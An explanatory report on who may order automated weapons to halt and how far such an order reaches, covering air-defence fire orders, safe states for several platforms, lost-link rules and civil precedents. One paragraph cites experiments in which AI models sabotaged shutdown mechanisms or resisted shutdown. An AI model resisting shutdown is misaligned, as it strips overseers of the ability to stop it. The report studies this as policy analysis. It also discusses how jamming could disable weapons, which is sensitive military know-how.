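# Who may halt an automated military force: setting halt authority by scope, from one platform to the whole force

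## What a tiered halt rule is and which forces it would govern

A tiered halt rule sets who in a military force may order automated weapons to stop, and it requires more people to agree as the order covers more of the force. One officer can stop one weapon, but stopping every weapon in a region takes several, and stopping the whole force may take more.

Suppose a launcher in an air-defence battery starts to treat a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. A battery is a group of launchers with a crew and a commander, and its launchers fire interceptors, which destroy missiles and drones in flight. The battery commander sees the error and immediately stops the launcher, without needing anyone else's agreement. This does little harm, because only one launcher is out of use until a technician has looked at it. An hour later, the commander begins to suspect the software. Every launcher in the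 theatre, the region under one wartime commander, runs the same version, so they may all be about to make the same mistake. Stopping them all would be prudent if the suspicion is right. If it is wrong, the halt would needlessly prevent the launchers from responding to an enemy attack. Under a tiered rule, the battery commander could raise the alarm, but several officers would have to approve the wider order.

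A *halt* is an order or automatic action that makes a weapon or support system stop some or all of what it is doing. Its *scope* is the set of units the order names: an engagement, a platform (one launcher, vehicle or aircraft), a unit, a sector, a theatre or the whole force. Each level of the rule is a *tier*, which pairs a scope with the people who may order a halt that wide. A *signatory* is a person whose approval counts towards the number of approvals a halt requires. A *local halt* covers only one platform, unit or engagement, whose commander or operator may order it. A *stand-down* covers a whole theatre or force, and a *partial halt* leaves part of the force operating.

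No military appears to have published a rule that sets how many signatures are needed to halt an automated force. Anyone writing one has to reason from related military and civil rules, incidents and simple models.

### Command, autonomy and the power to stop

The tiers would build on the chain of command, which every military already has. This is the line of authority that runs from a country's leaders through its senior officers to the person at the console. Each person in it takes orders from the one above and answers for those below. Automation has not formally changed this. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that responsibility for lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command".

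That operator's role varies by weapon. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American policy on autonomous weapons, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. The group must be a particular one, such as one formation of tanks, rather than all tanks of a given model. A homing missile that finds its own way to a chosen aircraft therefore counts as semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance. In practice, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon falls between the two, since it picks its own targets but lets an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. According to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, American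 policy does not require a human in the loop for every strike, though people often assume it does. The directive's text supports that reading, since it asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

A military can set different approval rules for stopping and starting. Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development, and three must do so again before fielding, whereas one operator can break off an engagement by a supervised weapon. The comparison is loose, because the officials approve a type of weapon and not each shot, but similar reasoning applies to launching. A launcher stopped in error can usually start again, while a shot fired in error can't be undone, so it makes sense to require more approval for launching than for stopping. This argument weakens as a halt covers more of the force, because if every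 launcher in a theatre stops during an attack, the damage from missiles that get through can't be undone either.

### How far automation has gone

Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Most still depend heavily on people. A typical mission with one small attack drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the strike.

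Some weapons have gone further. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia to weapons of this kind. Autonomy in its simplest form is old. One expert in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) gives the example of the anti-personnel mine, which goes off when someone steps on it. Another says the change came with drones that can engage a target nobody set in advance and adapt to their surroundings as they do so.

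CSIS nonetheless holds that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone. The apparent contradiction comes partly from a term whose definition no one can agree on, as Tan observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). CSIS means a drone that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellite positioning, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. At Bakhmut, people chose the area and the machines chose whom to hit inside it, which is enough to meet the directive's definition. This lower threshold is the one that matters for a halt rule, because once a weapon picks its own targets, its operator's remaining control is mostly the power to stop it.

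Software that does not look like a weapon matters at least as much. Ukraine's Delta system merges drone video, satellite data, acoustic sensors and civilian reports into one picture of the battlefield, and helps units keep their drones out of each other's way. CSIS expects such software to select targets and assign weapons on its own soon, and argues that it should then count as an autonomous weapon. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it is arguable whether it covers this software. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. However the software is classified, a halt rule has to cover it, because a rule for launchers and drones alone would leave out the software that supplies their targets.

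The United States is also about to reorganise the people in charge. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced the command on 30 September 2026. It would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", powers resembling those of an army or navy. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), gives the timetable:

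| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Officials confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers |
| 7 January 2027 | The Pentagon sends the president its choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | The command reaches initial operational capability |

A new unified combatant command needs legislation, but if Congress does not act, the memo allows the defense secretary to delegate existing powers instead. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will add its own component command. Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that the Army is setting up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. The joint command's approved mission is to integrate the forces and industry, build and sustain unmanned capabilities, and deliver "persistent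 combat power". It does not assign the power to halt them, and someone will have to assign it because a joint headquarters, service components and regional commanders are all involved with the same machines.

### Four kinds of stop

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that a halt is rarely one act with one result, despite what the phrase "kill switch" suggests, and sorts stops into four kinds by what makes them difficult. Perez is a legal scholar who writes about civilian technology and AI, but the scheme fits weapons well.

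The red button beside an escalator is an example of a *simple stop*. Anyone nearby can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and stopping is generally safe. The international standard for emergency stops calls for a single human action that overrides all other functions.

A chemical plant needs a *sequenced stop*, in which trained staff and automatic protections shut it down in a set order. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting power abruptly can cause a dangerous release. The sequence ends in a *safe state*, the condition in which a halted system should settle. A weapon's safe state might be to hold fire while still tracking.

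Halting a train is a *networked stop* because the difficulty is coordination. A passenger may notice the danger first and pull the alarm, but the driver has to respond and controllers have to deal with the trains behind.

Perez's fourth kind, the *distributed stop*, concerns AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own across many tools and computers. The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the firm that runs the servers can each stop only part of the activity, so a halt in one place may leave it running in another. A capable agent may also work around the halt.

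Perez notes that real cases can combine several kinds of stop. A local halt of an idle launcher is close to the escalator button, but anything wider combines the sequenced, networked and distributed stops. The sequence matters because a battery may have an interceptor in the air that still needs guidance. Coordination matters because batteries share radar data and divide targets among themselves, so halting one changes what the others have to do. Control is also spread across separate systems. According to CSIS, the American services are each building their own command software, and drone makers ship separate systems for their own products, so one order to stop everything would have to pass through several of them. The technology is also heading toward drones that fly without a radio link, which might not receive the order at all.

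It is much less clear whether military software would resist a halt. Perez cites experiments in which some AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs. Perez also cites a test built from realistic, harmless scenarios, in which resistance to shutdown was among the rarer kinds of misbehaviour, at roughly 16 per cent. Both findings concern general-purpose language models. The target recognition and navigation aids now routine in Ukraine are far narrower, so the scattered control is the more pressing problem for present forces. That could change if commanders delegate planning to AI agents.

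### A fictional theatre

This report uses an invented theatre to trace a halt from the order to its effects. The theatre has three sectors, each with the same three layers of defence: interceptor drones, four missile batteries and short-range guns. Each sector also has one computer, the fusion node, which combines reports from several radars into *tracks*, running estimates of where an object is and where it is going. The drones and batteries get their tracks from the node, while the guns have their own radar.

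| Part of the defence | In each sector | In the theatre | Source of its tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drones | one layer | three layers | the sector's fusion node |
| Missile batteries | 4 | 12 | the sector's fusion node |
| Short-range guns | one layer | three layers | their own radar |
| Fusion node | 1 | 3 | several radars, which it combines |

All the weapons are operator-supervised, meaning that once active they choose and engage incoming missiles and drones by themselves while a crew watches and can intervene. This suits air defence, where more missiles or drones may arrive than a crew could assign to weapons one by one. The directive waives its review by senior officials for supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed vessels against sudden or saturation attacks. The speed of these attacks also leaves little time to collect signatures.

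### Two errors and two complications

Every tier trades one kind of error against another. A *wrongful halt* is one that someone orders, through mistake, deception or malice, when the force should have kept operating. A *missed halt* is a needed halt that does not happen or comes too late.

Even with escalators, people may fail to press the stop button in an emergency, or may press it needlessly and put riders at risk. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. As Perez recounts, riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. But an emergency stop can also throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority once chose not to advertise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them, and it ordered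 prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

Adding a signatory to a halt rule, like leaving the button unadvertised, makes it harder for any officer to stop the force, whether that officer is mistaken, malicious or right. For one launcher, requiring few signatories is the easy choice, because a wrongful halt does little harm and a missed one may lead to the loss of an aircraft and its crew. For a theatre, both errors can be disastrous. A military cannot avoid this trade-off by treating every halt as the safe choice, because the directive's definition of failure expressly rules out minimising risk "by never engaging targets".

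A halt can stop more than the units it names, so the number of units named is a poor guide to how many signatures the order should need. In the fictional theatre, an officer who halts one fusion node names a single computer, but the drones and all four batteries in that sector lose their tracks and stop working too, leaving only the guns. The drones and batteries have a *dependency* on the node, meaning that they need its output. The halt's *effective scope* is everything that stops working as a result. A rule that counted only the units named in the order would let one person switch off most of a sector.

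A partial halt can also open a *gap*, an area, period or layer of the defence that is weaker than the defender planned. Suppose that officers halt the four batteries in one sector and leave the theatre's other eight running. An attacker who finds the gap can send everything through that sector, and the eight running batteries can't help if they are too far away to reach it.

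## Specifying what each halt order makes a weapon do

If a launcher mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile, the battery commander's order to "stop" could mean preventing the next shot, destroying an interceptor already in flight, keeping the launcher from firing at anything, or cutting its power. Choosing the wrong one could kill the aircraft's crew. A tiered rule therefore has to specify what each tier's order does to a weapon, as well as how many weapons it covers.

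### Orders about one target

American air-defence crews already have terms for some halt orders. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) lists *fire control orders*, which start or stop fire case by case.

*Hold fire* is the emergency order. The crew must stop firing and, if the equipment allows, keep missiles already in flight from reaching the target. A second manual, the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense*, specifies that the crew does this by diverting or destroying the missiles. Hold fire mainly protects friendly and neutral aircraft, so it is the order the battery commander needs.

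*Cease fire* and *cease engagement* are weaker orders than *hold fire*. The crew stops the firing sequence against a particular target but may keep tracking it, and missiles already in flight continue to the intercept. Commanders normally give cease fire to keep two units from shooting at the same target, not to end a fight. If a battery commander called "cease fire" instead of "hold fire" after launching at a friendly aircraft, the interceptor would continue toward it.

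*Engage hold* applies only to Patriot and THAAD, two American missile-defence systems that can fire in an automatic mode. It blocks automatic fire at one specified target but does not affect missiles already in flight. It is the closest of these orders to a halt written for an automated weapon, but it is mainly used to prevent a redundant second engagement while the first is still under way.

The techniques manual also defines *stop fire*, which pauses an engagement when something inside the firing unit is unsafe. Anyone in the unit who notices the problem may call it, and the engagement may resume once the crew has fixed it. It is unclear from the definition whether faulty target recognition would count as an unsafe condition.

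The orders hold fire, cease fire and engage hold apply only to the current engagement. After a hold fire, the launcher could still shoot at the next friendly aircraft that its software misidentifies. The battery commander also needs an order that takes the launcher out of automatic fire until a technician has checked it, and a tiered rule would have to include one.

The manuals also define hold fire slightly differently. In the techniques manual it applies to a specific target, while in the field manual it simply means to stop firing. Most of the field manual's definitions come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), which takes precedence over a single service's publications when they conflict. A halt rule would do well to use the joint wording, because an order that two batteries interpret differently is dangerous in an emergency.

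### Restricting a whole sector

For anything wider than one target, air-defence commanders set a *weapons control status*. It applies to a particular area and period, and a commander can limit it to certain weapons, a block of airspace or a type of aircraft. There are three:

| Status | What crews may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything they have not positively identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight (the normal status) | Only targets they have identified as hostile |
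| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on orders from proper higher authority |

If a commander puts one sector of the fictional theatre under weapons hold, the radars keep working, the fusion node keeps producing tracks, and the crews stay at their consoles with loaded launchers. The crews can still defend themselves, and a senior officer can order them to engage a particular missile, since fire control orders apply under any status. Weapons hold therefore restricts firing without shutting the system down, and a single message can lift it.

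The self-defence exception causes trouble when the reason for the halt is faulty software. In the U.S. Army techniques manual, self-defence takes precedence over the other rules of engagement. It extends to other forces nearby and covers demonstrated hostile intent as well as an actual attack. That makes sense when a person judges whether an attack is happening, but if a supervised autonomous launcher classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile heading for the battery, shooting it down will look like self-defence. Weapons hold would then still permit firing caused by the fault that prompted the order.

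A rule for automated weapons could fix this by pairing weapons hold with an order to switch off automatic fire, so that only a person can invoke self-defence. A crew working by hand would respond more slowly, however, and would probably miss some of the missiles in a mass attack.

Commanders can also change how much permission a unit needs. Under decentralised control, a higher headquarters watches and intervenes only by exception. Under centralised control, the unit has to ask before each engagement. The U.S. Army field manual recommends centralised control to reduce the risk to friendly aircraft. Moving a sector to it would put a human decision between the software and every shot without stopping the defence. But the manual generally exempts the Army's short-range weapons against rockets and small drones, because those engagements can't wait for approval. In the fictional theatre, the guns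 would probably need the same exemption.

A commander can go further by lowering a battery's *alert state*, which governs its crewing, radar emissions and readiness to fire. Units use lower states for maintenance and training. A lower state would suit a battery that technicians need to open up, but returning it to its earlier state takes longer than lifting weapons hold.

### Cutting power and stopping under control

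Factories have more exact terms for what a stop does to the machine itself. The international machinery standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, the controls bring it to rest under power and then cut the power. In category 2, they bring it to rest and leave the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

A category 0 stop for a missile battery would cut power to the launchers and the radar. In a category 1 stop, the crew would finish or abort any engagement and then shut down. A category 2 stop would resemble holding fire while still tracking. The comparison with factory machinery is loose, but it helps show why weapons need a different default. Unlike a factory press, which harms nobody when it is at rest with its power off, a battery in that state leaves the people it defends exposed. Category 2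 is therefore the sensible default for a battery. Category 1 suits a battery that needs repair, and category 0 makes sense only when power itself is the danger, as in an electrical fire.

As in a chemical plant, cutting power abruptly can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Suppose a battery has launched an interceptor at a friendly aircraft. If the missile takes guidance from the ground, cutting the radar's power may remove the crew's only means of diverting it. A missile with its own seeker might continue to the aircraft anyway. Cutting power, the most drastic way to stop the battery, would then defeat the purpose of a hold fire order.

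Civil law offers little help with choosing the right condition. Perez quotes the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", and notes that such requirements rarely define that state. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explained what a stop must preserve or when operation may resume. The EU Act doesn't apply to military systems, but a military rule that ordered weapons into "a safe state" without defining it would have the same weakness.

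### Safe states for four platforms

A halted **missile battery** should normally stop automatic fire, keep tracking and keep its crew in place. The order must also cover interceptors already in flight, and what should happen to them depends on the reason for the halt. If the launcher has fired at a friendly aircraft, the crew should destroy the interceptor. If an officer only suspects a software fault, an interceptor closing on a real enemy missile should continue, because destroying it would let the enemy missile through. During an attack, most interceptors in flight will probably be chasing real threats, so a halt across many batteries should stop new launches but leave those interceptors alone. Crews can then call hold fire on any target they believe is friendly.

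A **loitering munition** is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it dives into a target. It can't stop in mid-air, so when ordered to halt it has to break off any dive, climb away, make its warhead safe if the design permits, and circle somewhere the planners chose beforehand. An order given in the last moments of a dive will come too late. Fuel limits how long the munition can stay in its safe state. If it has twenty minutes of fuel and is ten minutes from a recovery site, its operators have ten minutes to lift the halt or bring it back. After that it will have to come down elsewhere, preferably where an explosion would hurt nobody. Some models can't land safely, so any long halt destroys them.

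Pausing before the attack is one way to make that less likely. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli, who studies the control of autonomous systems, proposes that a weapon wait for a limited period before any high-stakes action and abort if it has not received authorisation by then. A munition about to strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval, but it could reposition or gather more sensor data on its own.

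The U.S. Navy's three bad experiences with unarmed test boats in 2025 suggest that an **armed drone boat** is no easier to halt, even though it floats when its engine stops.

In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that ran Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and personnel towed them ashore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril said that "several" vessels needed a tow because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed,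 as Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The number of boats that idled and the exact fault are therefore uncertain.

Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints an account of the June accident from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Support vessels were towing drone boats out of a Californian harbour when an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released one boat's safety lock. Its autonomy software, made by L3Harris, was set to keep 80 metres away from every other object, a sensible precaution in open water, but the boat was tied to the vessel towing it. The drone boat sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control. It then turned toward the captain in the water, and another captain steered between them. The episode lasted three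 minutes, and the towboat's captain escaped serious injury. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently.

In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat struck it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported. According to The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025), the stalled boat was adrift, and the other approached at high speed and appeared to continue on its course afterwards.

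A cut engine is thus a poor safe state for a boat near other traffic. In a better one, the boat would lock its weapons, hold position or move slowly clear, broadcast its location and keep collision avoidance running. A boat under tow should instead keep its engine in neutral and its autonomy off. In either case, someone alongside needs a physical control that can stop it. The Navy has since used drone boats with Lattice as armed one-way attack craft against a decommissioned warship at the 2026 RIMPAC exercise, as Sandboxx's *Navy used reconnaissance sea drones to sink 820 foot warship* describes. If boats like these idled during a launch, sailors would have to confirm that the warheads were safe before attaching a tow line.

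A **track-fusion node** has no engine or warhead, but other units depend on its tracks, and the worst result of halting it may be that their crews don't notice it has stopped. If the node freezes and its last picture stays on the screens, a cruise missile travelling at 250 metres per second will be 5 kilometres from its displayed position after 20 seconds. A halted node should therefore mark its tracks as invalid and stop weapons from firing on them automatically. If the fault lies in the software that combines the radar reports, the node could still pass on the separate reports, with a warning that they haven't been merged or checked, so that crews know their picture is worse than usual.

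### When a weapon loses its link

A weapon can also halt without an order. If it loses contact with its operator, it must follow an instruction its designers or commanders chose in advance, such as to continue, circle, return or shut down. If that instruction is to stop, losing the link halts the weapon, so an enemy can halt it by jamming the link.

Under the U.S. Army field manual, a crewed air-defence unit that loses all communication with higher headquarters keeps fighting under its existing rules, and its commander takes full responsibility for what it does. Changes to those rules that were already scheduled still take effect on time, according to the techniques manual. A military could use scheduled changes to build in a halt that needs no radio. For example, permission for automatic fire might expire at 18:00 unless headquarters renews it. But an enemy could then switch off automatic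 fire by jamming the renewal, so this halt would suit a period when the software is in doubt better than the middle of an attack.

An uncrewed weapon has nobody on board to take over if its communications link fails. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (the HALO Act, S. 4697) in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026, and the bill went to the Armed Services Committee. Its communications clause would prohibit an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform with a lost or degraded link from choosing and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

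This clause is narrower than a full halt, because a drone that lost its link could still strike the tank its operator had picked. The clause also covers "general classes or specific types of targets", which is ambiguous. It may ban a drone from hunting for any tank of a given model after the link fails. It could also allow this as long as an operator selected that model beforehand, which would leave the drone to choose its own targets with nobody able to stop it. A halt rule should state plainly whether it allows this.

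The bill also does not define "degraded", although the definition could decide whether a weapon works at all under jamming. Suppose a jammer breaks the link for two seconds every minute, and after each break an operator needs 30 seconds to restore permission to fire. A weapon that halts at every break will be out of action more than half the time. If it tolerates breaks of up to ten seconds, this jamming will not halt it, but it may go on choosing targets for ten seconds after a real loss of contact. Designers have to choose how long a break the weapon should tolerate, and the right length depends on what it could hit in that time.

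Other parts of the bill would also create halts. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within its set time, area and targets would have to break it off until its operator and commander had evaluated the problem. Trained operators would also need clear procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". This wording could mean one switch for everything or a separate control for each function. In a battery, a single switch would turn off the radar along with the launchers.

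Oktenli argues that a weapon should default to inaction when authorisation is missing. The argument is strong for a loitering munition, because an abandoned attack is usually only a missed opportunity. It is much weaker for air defence, where inaction may let a missile hit a city. A reasonable rule would make attack weapons stop when they lose their link, and let defensive weapons continue as long as a crew on site can supervise them. The fictional theatre's interceptor drones fall between the two, because they are defensive but have nobody on board. They could finish engaging missiles that an operator had already selected, then return.

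Controls outside the weapon's own AI, preferably in hardware, must enforce every halt, whatever triggers it, because an enemy who can manipulate the AI's inputs may also fake permission to continue.

The times in this table are estimates based on what each halt requires people and machines to do, and not measurements.

| Halt | Resulting state | Time to take effect | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
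| Hold fire | The crew stops firing and diverts or destroys missiles in flight if it can | Seconds | The crew can fire again at once, but any destroyed missile is gone |
| Cease fire or cease engagement | No new shots at the target; tracking and missiles in flight continue | Seconds | Easy, by a new order to engage |
| Engage hold (Patriot and THAAD) | No automatic fire at one target; missiles in flight continue | Seconds | Easy |
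| Stop fire | The unit pauses its engagement | Seconds | After the crew fixes the unsafe condition |
| Weapons hold | Fire only in self-defence or on higher orders; tracking continues | Seconds to minutes, until the message reaches every crew | Easy, by a new message |
| Automatic fire off | People decide every shot; tracking continues | Seconds at one console, longer across a sector | Easy, unless the software needs repair |
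| Controlled shutdown | The crew ends its engagements, then powers down | Minutes | Slow, because the crew must restart and check the equipment |
| Immediate power cut | Launchers and radar go dead; the crew may lose control of missiles in flight | Almost immediate | Slow, and any harm done by an unguided missile is permanent |
| Lost-link default | The weapon finishes selected targets, circles, returns or shuts down, as set in advance | After the preset delay | Easy if the link returns in time; impossible once a munition has crashed or destroyed itself |

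## Deciding which commander may order which halt

If only the theatre commander could order hold fire, an interceptor fired at a friendly aircraft would hit it before the request reached headquarters. One mistaken operator could leave a whole sector almost undefended if any crew member could put it under weapons hold. The rule must assign each order to someone who can act in time and who knows enough about the battle to judge the harm that stopping would do, but often no single person meets both conditions.

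### How air-defence authority passes downward

American air-defence commanders already divide the power to restrict fire. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory that explains joint doctrine, describes the chain of delegation. The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, appoints an *area air defence commander* to control the defence against aircraft and missiles. That officer may delegate authority to regional or sector commanders. Control over weapons control status and fire control orders can then pass down to the people who direct individual weapons.

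The advisory recommends delegating authority to the lowest practical level, under conditions set by the area air defence commander. These conditions depend on the threat and on how complicated the engagements are, so a battery commander might lose a power held on a quiet day once many friendly aircraft are flying. The holder need not be in a headquarters, since an air battle manager aboard a radar aircraft can exercise a sector commander's authority.

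In the fictional theatre, this gives one area air defence commander, three sector commanders and twelve battery commanders. Suppose the area air defence commander sets weapons tight everywhere and lets the sector commanders change the status. A sector commander who distrusts the launchers' software could then order weapons hold without asking anyone. But the same commander might also be able to order weapons free, which would put friendly aircraft at more risk. The advisory does not separate the power to tighten the status from the power to loosen it, and a halt rule should. Commanders could tighten the status of their own units at any time, but never loosen it beyond what their superior has set. For example, a battery commander in a weapons-tight sector could impose weapons hold on the battery, but not weapons free.

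Commanders can restrict a force too much even when each halts only their own unit. If the four battery commanders in one sector each halt their own battery, the sector loses the use of all its missiles, although nobody responsible for the sector decided that it should. This could easily happen, because all four may see the same software fault or receive the same false picture from an enemy. A rule could require battery commanders to report every local halt to the sector commander immediately. Once two of the four batteries were halted, the other two commanders could still stop any single engagement, but would need the sector commander's consent to halt a whole battery.

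A battery also answers to two sets of superiors. Under the U.S. Army field manual, Army commanders command air-defence units, but control of their fire follows the joint force commander's directives and delegated authorities. In the fictional theatre, an army brigade commander would decide when a battery goes in for repair and the sector commander would decide what it may shoot at, so either could take it out of action. The brigade might withdraw a battery for a software repair an hour after the sector commander had decided that the sector couldn't spare it. Unless the fault endangers the crew or friendly forces, the sector commander should choose when the battery is withdrawn, because that officer knows what else is defending the sector.

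An air base commander with short-range weapons may also have authority to use them inside a zone around the base, and the area air defence commander may take tactical control of any weapon that can engage theatre-level targets. An order that halts "all guns in the sector" should specify whether it covers the base's guns. The self-defence exception may also differ. The Army's techniques manual extends it to other forces nearby, whereas the Air Force advisory leaves that to each operation's instructions. Under the same weapons hold, an army battery might therefore be allowed to defend a neighbouring base whose own guns were not allowed to defend the battery.

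A military would need to allocate halt authority separately for automated weapons that guard bases at home. American installation commanders on home territory normally act under separate rules for the use of force, or under federal law, and they have to coordinate with civil agencies. According to the advisory, this coordination can delay a response.

### Who may stop what in other fields

People on the spot have more authority to halt fire in artillery than in air defence. In American artillery units, anyone who sees something unsafe may call *check firing*, and the guns stop, so a private can stop a battery that a captain commands. This makes sense because nobody can recall a shell, and the person who notices the danger may be of any rank. However, infantry relying on the guns lose their support while the crew investigates, even if the call was a mistake.

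The same openness would suit a hold fire order for a single target. The battery's crew may share the machine's mistaken view of that target and so have no reason to stop. The aircraft's pilot, a neighbouring battery's crew or a controller watching another radar may know that the view is wrong. A halt rule should therefore let the battery act on a warning from any of them. An enemy could imitate such a warning by radio, but a false one would normally stop only one engagement, and the crew could check the caller's identity while diverting the missile.

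California's safety rules for oil refineries are a better guide to wider halts. Any employee, including a contractor's, may recommend shutting down an operation because of a hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order the shutdown. This division fits a process that is dangerous to stop abruptly, because the person who notices a leak may not know which valve to close first. However, the operator can ignore a recommendation, so a military version could require the person with halt authority to answer each one within a set time and record the reason for any refusal.

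In aviation, the authority to ground one aircraft is separate from the authority to ground every aircraft of its type. A U.S. Air Force mechanic who finds a dangerous defect can ground an aircraft by marking a red X in its maintenance records, but can't ground the rest of that model. In December 2023, a week after an Osprey crash off Japan killed all eight people aboard, the Air Force's special operations command and the Naval Air Systems Command grounded the American military's entire Osprey fleet. Investigators suspected that a part had failed but did not yet know why.

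This precedent matters for software, because a fault in shared software resembles a bad part in every aircraft of one model. The engineers responsible for the type are best placed to recognise the fault, and they belong to no particular sector. But the Osprey mainly carries people and cargo, and the services had other aircraft that could do much of its work during the three months it was grounded. A theatre under missile attack may have no substitute for its launchers. Engineers should have a strong say in halting a software version, but they should not decide alone, because they do not know what the enemy is about to do.

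Several authorities can also share the power to halt a type, each within its own area. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China's regulator grounded the model the next day, European regulators the day after, and the United States a day later. Because each regulator controlled its own airspace, a cautious one could act without persuading the rest. Sector commanders with similar independence could each halt a suspect software version in their own sector. However, unlike the regulators, the sectors of an air defence depend on one another for protection.

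American air traffic control went from a regional halt to a national one within an hour on 11 September 2001. The second plane hit the World Trade Center at 9:03 a.m. Within minutes, the control centre near Boston had stopped departures from airports in its region. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then stopped flights bound for New York's airspace, first from nearby regions and soon from the whole country. By about 9:25 its national command centre had halted all civilian take-offs. Some twenty minutes later Ben Sliney, the national operations manager, who was on his first day in the job, ordered every civilian plane in the air to land.

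The FAA's sequence shows that a halt can widen quickly when each level already knows what it may stop. The FAA could let one official order such a wide halt because a wrongful one would have been expensive and inconvenient, but probably not deadly. Planes are safe on the ground, and grounding them removed possible weapons from the sky. The equivalent order in air defence would remove the defenders, so there is still a case for requiring more people as the scope of a halt grows.

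Railways give even junior staff wide authority for the same reason. Someone beside the track can wave down one train. On British railways, a driver or signaller who learns of a danger can send an emergency radio call that stops trains throughout the surrounding area. A stationary train under working signals is usually safe, so nobody needs to get approval first, even though the call may stop a dozen trains.

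### What American policy requires

The operators of the railway and the refinery don't have to fight an enemy while they decide whether to halt. The United States has a policy for automated weapons used in combat, but it deals far more with whether people can stop a weapon than with who may stop several.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. The department's ethical principles, which the directive repeats, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. These provisions support strong halt authority at the lowest tier, because they give the operator the means to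 stop the weapon.

They don't settle who may use those means across a sector. The nearest thing to a theatre-level duty is the directive's requirement that *combatant commanders*, the senior officers who run American forces in a region or function, use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' design, testing and approval. If a software update made every launcher in a theatre behave in ways nobody had tested, a combatant commander would arguably have to stop using the launchers, or at least their automatic mode. But this is an inference from a general duty, and the requirement includes no procedure for a halt.

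*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the U.S. Army War College, identifies a similar omission. Deveraux argues that the directive has a detailed process for approving the development of autonomous weapons but offers commanders little guidance on when, where and how to use them. The monograph proposes rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability to fill this gap, and warns against keeping the authority to release weapons at unnecessarily high levels.

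Deveraux also thinks the debate focuses too much on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. On this view, people exercise judgment when they design the weapon, plan the mission and set its limits. A well-chosen area and target list can prevent many bad engagements that an operator would be too slow to stop, but planning can't remove the need for halt authority. Even if the battery commander in the running example has planned the defence perfectly, a launcher may still mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. The monograph itself treats defence against incoming missiles as a partnership between people and machines, which leaves the crew a role after activation.

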